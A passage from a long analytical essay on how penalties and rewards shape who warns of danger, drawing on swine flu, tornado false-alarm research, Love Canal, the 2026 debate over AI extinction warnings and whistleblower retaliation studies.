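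Sencer's staff and Mathews risked blame for missing a threat because protecting the public was their job. An outsider, or a junior employee whose worries nobody knows about, rarely runs that risk. Penalties for alarm therefore affect these people most, since nobody would notice their silence.

The advisers' private odds may also have justified some kind of warning. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading and a separate 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918, Mathews's figure of a million deaths implies 400 expected deaths, against about 20 from the side effect. This comparison overstates the vaccine's benefit by assuming that it would have prevented every death, but it shows that a low probability alone doesn't make a warning foolish.

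Neustadt and Fineberg mainly objected to how the officials used the warning. Sencer had combined two decisions, making the vaccine and giving it to everyone, into one with a two-week deadline. They would have accepted making the vaccine at the first hint of a killer virus, but thought that "one cannot reasonably stick it into people without more concrete evidence". Sencer could, for example, have made the injections depend on a second outbreak.

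They also criticised the refusal to state probabilities. Sencer and his superior, Theodore Cooper, were proud of not putting a number on the risk, even when Mathews and Ford wanted one. An adviser who meant 2% and one who meant 20% could therefore support the same recommendation, and nobody could later tell which of them had judged the risk better.

Forecasts of mass famine in the late 1960s could have done a different kind of harm. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. William and Paul Paddock's *Famine 1975!* (1967) urged the United States to stop sending food to countries the Paddocks considered beyond saving, including India. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than predicted, and India's wheat harvest rose steeply as farmers adopted new varieties. If the American government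 had followed the Paddocks' advice, the false alarm could itself have caused people to starve.

### Whether people stop listening

The cry-wolf effect is people's tendency to respond less to warnings after earlier ones proved false. If the effect is strong, every false alarm makes later true warnings less useful, so C is much larger than the money wasted.

This kind of filter is easy to find in animals. *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness to alarm* describes an experiment in which magpies in Western Australia heard recorded alarm calls. With no snake present, the birds spent 59% of their time vigilant after the first call and only 9% after the eighth. With a snake present, vigilance fell much less, from 72% to 56%. But the birds with no snake present heard eight false alarms and no true ones, which is a harsher test than most human warning systems face.

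The strongest evidence that false alarms lead to deaths comes from tornadoes. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 onwards. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms, after accounting for factors such as the tornado's strength and how much notice people had. Simmons later told The Christian Science Monitor that there was merit in reducing false alarms, although forecasters who do so are likely to miss more tornadoes.

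Casualty records don't show what people did when they heard a warning, however. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked people within a month of severe storms what they had done. For each extra ten percentage points in a county's false alarm ratio, the odds that a respondent had taken any protective action were about 18% lower, though Trainor and colleagues cautioned that this result still needed corroboration. Residents seemed hardly aware of the false alarms. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of all warnings were false in most areas. Any effect of false alarms on behaviour therefore probably didn't depend on people keeping count of them.

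Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no cry wolf effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States. On average, about 87% of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed 39%. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they had taken protective action. After a false alarm they mostly reported relief and gratitude, and 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings. But stated intentions are weak evidence, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false, which reduced the variation in the data.

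Experiments avoid the problem that counties differ in many other ways. In LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was above 20%. A computer advised some students to salt when the chance was at least 10%, and others when it was at least 20%, 30% or 40%. Lower thresholds led to a larger share of false alarms in its advice to salt, from 53% with the 40% threshold to 68% with the 10% threshold.

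Among the 354 students in the analysis, those with the most false alarms did worst. Students who had advice with the 10% threshold and no other help made decisions with an expected cost of $1,084 a night, the same as students who had no advice. But raising the threshold from 20% to 30% made no significant difference to the quality of students' decisions, their trust or how closely they followed the advice.

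Telling students the probability of a freeze cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night for those with the 20% threshold, and they followed the advice more closely. LeClerc and Susan Joslyn later published this work as *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015).

The results suggest that the cry-wolf effect is real but modest at the false alarm rates typical of weather warnings. It could be larger for rarer dangers, where perhaps eleven warnings in twelve are false. It is also unclear how far the results apply to individuals. A weather service issues many warnings under one name, so it can lose or regain trust over time. Someone who warns once about an unprecedented danger may damage only their own reputation, or also that of every expert who later raises a similar concern, and tornado studies can't show which.

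### Who speaks despite a flat penalty

The main objection to relying on ridicule is that the penalty K differs from person to person. A retired columnist who doesn't care what people think might have a K of 0.5, and so will speak once the probability reaches about 7%. A junior engineer who could lose a career might have a K of 10, and would speak only once it reaches 52%. If the columnist thinks there is an 8% chance that a dam will fail, and the engineer thinks there is a 40% chance, officials hear only from the columnist.

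A flat penalty makes each person wait for better evidence. But it deters people less if they are brave, wealthy or indifferent to opinion, and they may not be the ones with the best evidence. Bold people might also be better forecasters, but their record would have to be checked to know. If they aren't, officials will hear many weak warnings and may conclude that warners in general are unreliable. That invites more ridicule, which silences more of the careful people.

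Ridicule tends to penalize correct and mistaken warnings alike, because it usually comes long before anyone knows which are which. Defenders of such penalties can answer that an engineer with careful measurements attracts less mockery than one with a hunch, so the penalty falls most heavily on weak arguments. This is plausible where colleagues have judged many similar claims before, but less so when the danger has no precedent or the warner can't show anyone the evidence.

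Even experts may judge a warning by the reputation of the person giving it. At the March 1976 meeting, Russell Alexander, a professor of public health, wanted more evidence before vaccinating everyone because he thought doctors should be conservative about putting foreign material into 200 million people. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, his colleagues found him easy to discount because he was known for urging caution at earlier meetings. A reporter who was there remembered him asking at what point they would stop preparing to immunise everyone and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

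## The case that alarm is rewarded more than it is punished

At the March 1976 meeting on swine flu, colleagues discounted the expert who urged restraint. Some people think this is the usual pattern because alarm brings attention, votes, donations or sales, while anyone who doubts it looks callous or corrupt. They think officials therefore hear too much about danger and too little from sceptics. Timur Kuran, an economist who studied hidden opinions under communism, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein give the fullest account of how this could happen.

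### How a scare feeds itself

Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) builds on the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes it easier to recall, so it seems more likely, and people talk about it more. Some repeat the claim because they know little and assume that other people know better. Others repeat it, or hide their doubts, to win approval.

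The first motive can mislead a whole town even if everyone is honest. Suppose residents must judge whether buried waste is dangerous, and at first they think danger and safety are equally likely. Each privately sees evidence that points the right way 60% of the time. They speak in turn, each saying which seems more likely, and go by their own evidence if the two seem equally likely.

If the first two residents both say the waste is dangerous, a third whose evidence suggests safety will reason that this evidence cancels out only one of the warnings. That leaves a 60% chance of danger, so the third resident also calls the waste dangerous. The fourth learns nothing from the third's warning and reasons the same way, as does everyone after. An official who hears 100 warnings is getting evidence from only two people. If the waste is harmless, the residents will still agree that it is dangerous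 about 31% of the time. An official who could see all 100 pieces of evidence would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

The same arithmetic works in reverse, so 31% of the time, residents living on dangerous waste would agree that it was safe. Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can hide serious dangers and that many people can die as a result. Cascades therefore produce too much alarm on average only if something else favours alarm, such as campaigners, the media or officials' fear of blame.

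Kuran and Sunstein find all of these at Love Canal in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste before selling the land to the school board for $1. Developers later built more than 200 houses there. The canal overflowed in 1976, and local newspapers began reporting residents' fears. Tests found carcinogens in basements at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not consider threatening.

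Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went door to door with a petition and became president of the homeowners' association. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people like her, who try to start a cascade that will advance their cause. They think most availability entrepreneurs probably believe what they say.

In August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave temporarily, which led other residents to ask why they should stay. Governor Hugh Carey was in a close race for re-election, and residents were calling him a murderer to his face. He agreed to move 239 families at the state's expense.

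Doubters found it harder to speak up as the alarm grew. When researchers told Congress in early 1979 that miscarriages and other illnesses were extremely common in the area, anyone who questioned their data risked fierce criticism, and people accused sceptics of joining a cover-up. Other scientists thoroughly discredited the data two years later. A panel that Carey appointed in 1980 endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but that May President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Congress then passed the Superfund law, which committed $1.6 billion over five years to cleaning up waste sites.

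So officials received reassuring evidence but had little to gain by acting on it. Kuran and Sunstein suggest that an official who thinks a spill is harmless may still play up the danger as "reputational insurance", in case others later decide it was harmful. The health secretary in 1976 similarly worried about having to explain a missed pandemic.

Love Canal is one of three scares that Kuran and Sunstein chose because they thought the public had overreacted, so it isn't evidence of how often alarm is excessive. The waste was real, and the EPA was already drafting a law on such sites before the publicity. Kuran and Sunstein also say that campaigns like Gibbs's often do good by overcoming apathy. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) object to Sunstein's wider programme in *Fear of Democracy*, arguing that rules about risk also endorse contested cultural values. If so, the public can disagree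 with the experts without misunderstanding the facts.

### What readers click on

The media could tilt a cascade towards alarm if bad news attracts more readers. The clickbait website Upworthy provided an unusually good test of whether it does between 2013 and 2015, when it randomly assigned visitors different headlines for the same story. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these trials, in which visitors saw headlines about 205 million times.

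In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. About 1.4% of views led to a click, so an extra negative word brought about three more clicks per 10,000 views, a small gain that a large site can get on every story.

However, words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, which the researchers had not predicted, while words associated with sadness increased them. The trials are therefore better evidence that readers prefer bad news than that they prefer warnings. Some earlier studies suggest that people share frightening stories more readily than they click on them. The trials also compared only versions of the same story, so they can't show whether editors would turn down a calm assessment of a risk in favour of a frightening one.

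### The charges against people who warn about AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, in *Availability Cascades*, calls Kuran and Sunstein's idea the most important he has come across in 20 years. Critics of warnings about AI often claim that the people giving them profit from doing so, which the theory does not require.

Some critics say that talk of extinction advertises AI products. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Michael Serazio wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising". Customers may assume that an AI capable of wiping out civilisation can handle their emails. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour adds that such warnings signal to investors that the work is important enough to deserve unprecedented sums, and distract from damage that AI is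 already doing. Ioan Marc Jones, in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), calls the predictions "self-promotion masquerading as self-criticism" and blames journalists for repeating probabilities of extinction without asking for evidence.

A second charge is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Safety rules that a large company can afford might keep smaller rivals out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the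 company agreed with the administration in many areas.

The argument continued in August 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed a central regulator like the one that oversees American stockbrokers (Semafor, *Amodei addresses AI backlash*, 2026). Sacks called this a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

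A third charge concerns money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and treats AI as a possible threat to humanity's survival. The movement has funded AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, whose survey of AI researchers led to headlines in January 2024 about a 5% chance of extinction. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt said that more and more people were having second thoughts about "letting effective altruism set the agenda" for AI and its regulation. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, objected that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction.

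Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought. The funding is a reason to check the questions for bias, but it isn't evidence of how anyone answered them. Dietterich refused to take part because of the questions. If other doubters did the same, the survey would have overstated the level of worry even if nobody was afraid to speak.

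### Who gains from alarm

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, argues that the charges of marketing and capture are plainly false. Researchers with no stake in AI companies are just as worried as those with one, and some employees have given up large sums by resigning to warn people. Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he already worried that competition would make companies neglect safety, and hoped that they could be made to cooperate.

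This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, and it badly weakens the idea that companies invented the danger to raise money. It is weaker evidence about whether alarm is rewarded. Serazio says the warnings help sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to, and a sincere person can still be promoted, funded or quoted more often because others find the message useful. The question for officials is whether they hear more from worried people than they would if nobody gained or lost by speaking.

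The evidence on that is mixed even for company heads. Nitzberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for federal regulation. One day's trading can't show why investors bought.

Alarm had also threatened the share offering that made such trading possible. After Coxon's warning in September, Sacks said that Anthropic must pause the offering until someone could investigate the claims (The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*). On 5 October the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote to Amodei, complaining of an "alarmist approach". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes Moreno asking how the company could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning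 that "your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", and wanted him to talk more about national security.

Moreno's complaint is hard to reconcile with the charge that alarm is marketing. Serazio thinks talk of extinction makes the company more attractive to investors, while Moreno thought it should put them off. A senator's letter just before a share offering is also a social penalty for alarm, though a mild one for the head of a company that investors were discussing valuing at close to $2 trillion.

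Reported industry opposition to mandatory reviews is some evidence against the capture charge. In the same week two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, asked the Treasury and other departments why the government had abandoned a plan for mandatory 60-day reviews of the most advanced models. The Chinese financial journalist 李 reported in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* that the senators cited press accounts that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to the draft, after which the reviews became voluntary. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out rivals would be expected to welcome such a plan, though it might oppose one set of rules while seeking another that suited it better.

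Campaigners face different incentives. Those whose donors care about extinction have a reason to stress it, but the wider public seems to reward other messages. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). They concluded that talk of existential risk had not led to sustained mobilisation, and that talk of jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more. A campaigner who only wanted a large audience would therefore probably talk about unemployment rather than extinction.

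The earlier formula for when a conscientious person speaks shows how much these differences could matter. With a personal reward A for warning as well as a penalty K, the threshold becomes

p > (C + K − A) / (B + C).

With B at 20 and C at 1 again, a company head whose reward and penalty cancel out will speak once the chance of disaster reaches 5%, which is the threshold the public would want. A campaigner with a reward of 1 and no penalty will speak however small the chance is, while the junior engineer with a career to lose still waits until it reaches 52%. Officials could then hear a lot of alarm from campaigners and still miss a well-founded warning from someone inside a company.

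### Whether extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics say that even sincere warnings do harm by drawing attention away from problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits, or read nothing. All then rated various risks.

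Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, the catastrophe headlines did lower the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but this result was on the edge of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not appear in the third and largest experiment.

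The experiments are therefore evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide among risks. They can't show whether a minister with one free afternoon, or a foundation with one grant to give, will prioritize the risk of extinction over bias.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, likewise leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

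### What doubters pay

The theory of availability cascades predicts that doubters will be punished for speaking, as they were at Love Canal. Published examples from the AI debate are much milder. When Emma Hoes announced the results of the experiments on social media, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction, called her wording "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate". But the post accepted her finding, and a rebuke over two words gives a researcher little reason to stop publishing.

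Some doubters are powerful. Sacks, at the White House, and Moreno, in the Senate, both attacked Anthropic, and neither seems to have suffered for it. Doubters could still be penalised in places where most people are worried, since Kuran and Sunstein expect separate cascades in separate communities. They imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to sceptical supervisors and then exaggerates it to reporters. Similarly, a sceptic at an AI safety organisation might keep quiet at work, and so might a worried engineer at a company racing to release its next model.

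## What whistleblowers lose, and whether it keeps others quiet

The junior engineer's penalty of 10 was invented. Researchers have come closest to measuring real penalties by studying whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. Many whistleblowers end up in court or in the news, so researchers can count how many lose their jobs, see who recovers, and test whether the fear of dismissal keeps other employees quiet.

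### How much whistleblowers lose

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, dropped those that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for small sums, and read about 800 news articles on each remaining case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

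In 10 (37%) of the 27 employee cases that Dyck and colleagues examined closely, the whistleblower hid their identity. Of the 17 who gave their names, 14 (82%) said that the company had dismissed them, pushed them into resigning or significantly changed their duties. With only 17 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 96%. Five of the 17 had sued for wrongful dismissal, and it is unclear whether they lost their jobs for complaining internally or exposed the fraud in revenge for losing them.

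In *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) studied a much larger set of cases, brought under the False Claims Act. This American law lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. Among 897 employees who had complained to their employer before suing, about 80% alleged retaliation, almost the same share as in the smaller study. Of these employees, 37% said they had been dismissed and 16% said they had been harassed.

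The long-term results are milder. Dey and colleagues found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. They had spent an average of 1.1 years between jobs. Of the 89, 52% had found a job at least as good as the one they left, 10% had taken a worse job, and 21% worked for themselves.

To estimate lasting losses, the researchers matched 86 of these people with colleagues of similar age and position at the same company, and compared the median incomes of their neighbourhoods. After the lawsuits, whistleblowers' neighbourhood income fell by 7.3% to 8.6% relative to their colleagues', or $5,500 to $6,500 a year, and the gap lasted ten years.

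Neighbourhood income is a crude proxy for personal income, because someone who goes a year without pay may lose around $50,000, the typical salary at a listed company, without moving house. People whose careers collapsed may also be less likely to keep a profile on a networking site, which would make the group look more successful than whistleblowers in general.

Dey and colleagues estimate that the average whistleblower can expect a reward of about $140,000, which would cover the annual loss for more than 20 years. They multiply the share of lawsuits that end in a settlement (18.5%) by the average settlement ($3.8 million) and the whistleblower's usual share (20%). So more than four in five whistleblowers receive nothing, while the rest receive about $760,000 on average, typically four years after filing. Someone who warns that a dam is unsafe can't expect such a reward, because there is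 no stolen money to recover.

The study found no evidence of social penalties, but it measured them by divorces, traffic violations and legal records. These would not show that an engineer's former colleagues had stopped returning her calls. The result is therefore weak evidence about ridicule and exclusion, the penalties most likely to follow an unpopular warning.

The two studies seem to disagree mainly because they cover different cases and different lengths of time. Dyck and colleagues looked at large frauds that received heavy press coverage, and recorded what happened to the whistleblower around the time of exposure. Dey and colleagues included lawsuits that hardly anyone heard about and followed people for up to ten years. Neither study covers employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem, since those employees had no reason to sue or talk to a reporter.

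Fame alone does not seem to bring more retaliation. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Between 57% and 67% had suffered retaliation, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. That is lower than the rate among the plaintiffs, who had a legal reason to list every slight. Whistleblowing had harmed the careers of 43% to 57% and helped those of 17% to 30%. Four of the 30 had received death threats.

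### Who bears the losses

Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos found that the income losses fell on rank-and-file employees and middle managers, while senior managers lived in richer neighbourhoods five years after suing. Their short summary, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, states that middle managers do not appear to incur substantial costs either, but the full paper's breakdown by rank contradicts this. The good result for senior managers is fragile, since only six of the 89 people with known careers were senior managers, and none of the six went straight to a job as good as the one they had left.

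Senior people may also see more retaliation than they suffer. EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that about four in ten board members said they had faced retaliation for reporting misconduct or had seen someone else suffer for it, compared with 16% of employees. In the previous two years, 43% of board members had kept a concern to themselves, compared with 19% of employees. These figures suggest that seniority doesn't ensure that people speak up, but they don't show that any single report is riskier for board members, who hear about more misconduct than most employees do.

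Outsiders who expose fraud do much better than employees. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed frauds with 154 others in similar jobs at the same publications. Within a year, 18% of those who had exposed a fraud had been promoted and none had been demoted, while 10% of the others had been promoted and 12% demoted. Financial analysts who exposed frauds were no more likely to be promoted than other analysts, but less likely to be demoted. Auditors who did so were more likely to lose the client. The penalty is therefore heaviest for the people closest to the facts, because the company they expose also pays them.

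### Why surveys disagree about retaliation

Surveys put the share of employees who suffer for reporting misconduct at anywhere from 8% to 79%. The lowest figure comes from a survey of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* describes the survey, which Marcia Miceli of Ohio State University co-wrote. The best-known American series comes from the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI). Its research arm put the rate at 22% in 2011, according to *Why Whistleblowers Lose* (Modesitt, 2013). ECI's figure was 79% for 2020, according to an ethics brief on *Workplace Retaliation* (EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics, 2022), and 49% for 2023 (ECI, 2025).

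The Institute of Business Ethics' *Bullying and sexual harassment go unreported as employees fear retaliation* summarises a 2024 survey of 12,000 employees in 16 countries, which found that 46% of those who raised concerns faced retaliation or some other disadvantage.

| Group | Share reporting retaliation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 490 internal auditors who reported misconduct | 8% | *Whistle-blowers face retaliation* |
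| US employees, 2011 | 22% | ECI's research arm, in Modesitt |
| Employees in 16 countries, 2024 | 46% | Institute of Business Ethics |
| US employees, 2023 | 49% | ECI |
| 30 notable whistleblowers | 57–67% | Beri and Baker |
| US employees, 2020 | 79% | ECI, in EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics |
| 897 plaintiffs who had complained internally | 80% | Dey and colleagues |
| 17 named employees in large fraud cases | 82% | Dyck and colleagues |

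Part of the gap comes from who was surveyed. Companies employ internal auditors to find misconduct, so an auditor who reports it is not defying the company. In Miceli's survey, retaliation was also more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance, when the wrongdoing had harmed the public, and when the company left the complaint unresolved. Most of the auditors had reported waste, embezzlement or bribes, which a company can usually stop without losing business. Someone who says a company's main product is dangerous is in a much worse position.

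Reported rates of retaliation also depend on how it is defined. In a University of Chicago dissertation, Sussek cites ECI's work for a list of consequences that includes shunning, verbal abuse and poor performance reviews. A question that counts shunning will produce a much higher rate than one that counts only dismissals. ECI also calls its measure perceived retaliation, and an employee who gets a bad review after complaining can't easily tell whether the complaint caused it. ECI's American figures went from 22% to 79% to 49% in twelve years, probably because of changes in how it measured retaliation as well as in how employers behaved.

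These rates also leave out everyone who stayed quiet for fear of retaliation. Suppose 100 employees see misconduct. Half have vindictive managers, who punish 80% of those who complain, and half have tolerant ones, who punish 10%. If everyone complains, the retaliation rate is 45%. If only 10 of the 50 employees with vindictive managers complain, the rate falls to 22%, even though the managers are just as vindictive as before. A low rate can therefore mean that managers are tolerant or that employees are too frightened to complain.

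This may be why countries with more retaliation do not always have less reporting. Among the countries whose ECI results appear in PR Newswire's *Global Workplace Survey*, India had the highest rates of both reporting misconduct (82%) and retaliation (74%).

The recent American figures are harder to explain. Between 2020 and 2023, the share of employees who reported the misconduct they saw fell from 71% to 64%, even though retaliation also fell. Out of every 100 employees who saw misconduct, about 56 reported it and suffered retaliation in 2020, compared with about 31 in 2023. The drop in reporting explains little of the fall in the retaliation rate. Even if the 7 fewer who reported would all have suffered retaliation, their silence would have lowered the rate only from 79% to 77%. So either people were slow to notice that reporting had become safer, or something else kept them quiet. ECI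 points to weaker ethical culture, since only 56% of employees viewed their organisation's culture positively, the lowest share in ten years.

### Complaints to the boss and complaints to the government

An early warning usually goes to a manager first, as it did at Thiokol, so it matters whether internal reports are riskier than external ones. In *Empirical Data Supports Efforts to Reform Internal Corporate Whistleblower Protections*, Kohn, Petit and colleagues read eight years of American court decisions on retaliation against people who had reported financial misconduct. Of 102 cases, 91% involved employees who had complained only inside the company, 5% only to the government, and 4% to both. They conclude that internal whistleblowers face higher rates of retaliation.

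That conclusion needs a base rate, the share of all whistleblowers who complain only internally. Suppose 1,000 employees report misconduct, 910 of them only to their employer, and 10% of each group suffer retaliation. Then 91 of the 100 retaliation cases will involve internal-only reports, although both routes are equally risky. If only half of whistleblowers complained solely to their employer, and they still made up 91% of retaliation cases, that route would be about ten times as risky as the others. If 95% did, it would be about half as risky.

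None of these studies covers everyone who reports a concern. Dey and colleagues read the court documents of 1,666 employee whistleblowers and found that 897 of them, or 54%, had told their employer first. But all 1,666 later sued, so the count leaves out everyone who complained to a manager and then let the matter drop. These people probably far outnumber those who go to court, and including them would push the share who tell their employer first well above 54%.

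Internal reports could still be riskier, since a company can't punish someone for a report it never hears about. Stephen Kohn runs a law firm for whistleblowers, so he has a professional interest in that conclusion, but the main problem with the argument is the missing number.

### Whether fear keeps people quiet

To test whether fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, researchers need something that changes how much retaliation hurts without changing the amount of misconduct. Unemployment benefits come close, because they reduce the financial harm of losing a job. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when American benefits rose sharply, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties after these increases, so at least some of the complaints people had been holding back were true.

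The effect was concentrated in companies whose employee relations, internal controls and monitoring suggested a higher risk of retaliation, which makes it more likely that fear of retaliation was the cause. This is the best evidence so far that penalties silence true reports, but it doesn't show how many of the extra complaints were unfounded, so it can't settle whether fear was also filtering out bad ones.

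Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, tested what happens when losing a job costs employees more. North Carolina cut its maximum weekly unemployment benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. If fear of dismissal matters, employees should have complained only about more serious or better-documented harassment, so a larger share of complaints should have had merit. The federal agency that handles these complaints treats a case as having merit if the company settles or the agency's own investigation supports the claim. The share with merit rose by seven percentage points, an increase of more than 30% relative to states that had not made such cuts.

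The remaining complaints were stronger, but this doesn't prove that the filter works, because a complaint the agency considers without merit may still describe real harassment that fell short of the legal standard. The filter was also already very strict. In anonymous surveys, about one American worker in 28 reports having been sexually harassed in a year, while about one in 11,000 files a formal complaint, which means that roughly one victim in 400 files.

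Silence can also lead to injuries. Dahl and Knepper cite research by Grittner and Johnson, who found that an American immigration enforcement programme made Hispanic workers less willing to complain about working conditions, and that injury rates then rose. Dahl and Knepper also cite a study that found serious injuries fell by 12% in states that passed whistleblower protections in the 1970s and 1980s.

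People cite futility about as often as fear when they explain their own silence. In a Gallup survey, 43% of employees with first-hand knowledge of unethical behaviour said they had reported it. The top reasons for not reporting included the belief that nobody would act (22%) and fear of retaliation (20%). The Institute of Business Ethics found the two reasons tied at 34%. In ECI's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), which covers more than 75,000 employees in 42 countries, 62% saw at least one risk of personal harm in reporting, and 24% doubted that their report would stay confidential.

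Employees who expect companies to ignore their complaints may be right. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues read, employees said that companies had ignored 60% of their internal complaints and investigated only 6%. But people whose complaints led to action would seldom have needed to sue, so the lawsuits may overstate how often companies ignore complaints.

Fear and futility also reinforce each other. Take the conscientious warner from the earlier example and let q be the chance that anyone acts on the warning. A warning that everyone ignores brings neither the benefit B nor the cost C of a false alarm, but the warner still pays the penalty K. The warner therefore speaks when q(pB − (1 − p)C) is greater than K, or

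p > (C + K/q) / (B + C).

With B at 20, C at 1 and K at 5, someone who is sure of a response speaks once the danger is at least 29% likely. If the chance of a response is one in two, that threshold rises to 52%, and if it is one in four, the person speaks only when certain of the danger. Without a penalty (K = 0), the threshold stays at 5% however small the chance of a response. An employee who truthfully says "nothing would have changed" may therefore have kept quiet partly because of a penalty, and halving the penalty would do as much to encourage that person to speak as doubling the chance of a response.

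### Wrongdoing that has happened and harm that has not

Nearly all of this evidence concerns misconduct that had already happened or was still going on. At least 90% of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, and in 80% of cases it was continuing when they reported it. An investigator could check their claims against invoices, emails or test records. An early warning is usually a judgment about something that may never happen, and no record could prove it.

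Someone who warns of a small chance of disaster, as Rajan did, is probably worse off than a whistleblower in one respect, because they usually get no proof that they were right. A settlement gives a whistleblower some proof, which may help with the next employer.

Warners may be safer in another respect, because saying that a technology could go wrong in ten years accuses nobody of a crime. Employers therefore have less reason to dismiss them than a whistleblower whose report of fraud could send a manager to prison, so the 80% rates are a poor guide to what warners should expect. Warners are more likely to suffer stigma, which none of these studies measured well.

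Safety complaints are the closest match to early warnings, because an employee can report an unguarded machine before it has hurt anyone. The finding that fear suppresses these complaints is therefore more relevant here than any finding about fraud. But an inspector can check the machine against a written rule, and no such rule existed for most of the dangers that early warners have raised.

Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, and after the accident he exposed the flaws in the decision to go ahead. Modesitt recounts that Boisjoly then suffered post-traumatic stress disorder and that his career, in his words, ended up "in the toilet big time". The sources Modesitt cites link this to what Boisjoly revealed after seven astronauts had died, when investigators could check his account, rather than to his warning before the launch.

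## Whether the economists brushed aside before 2008 were better forecasters

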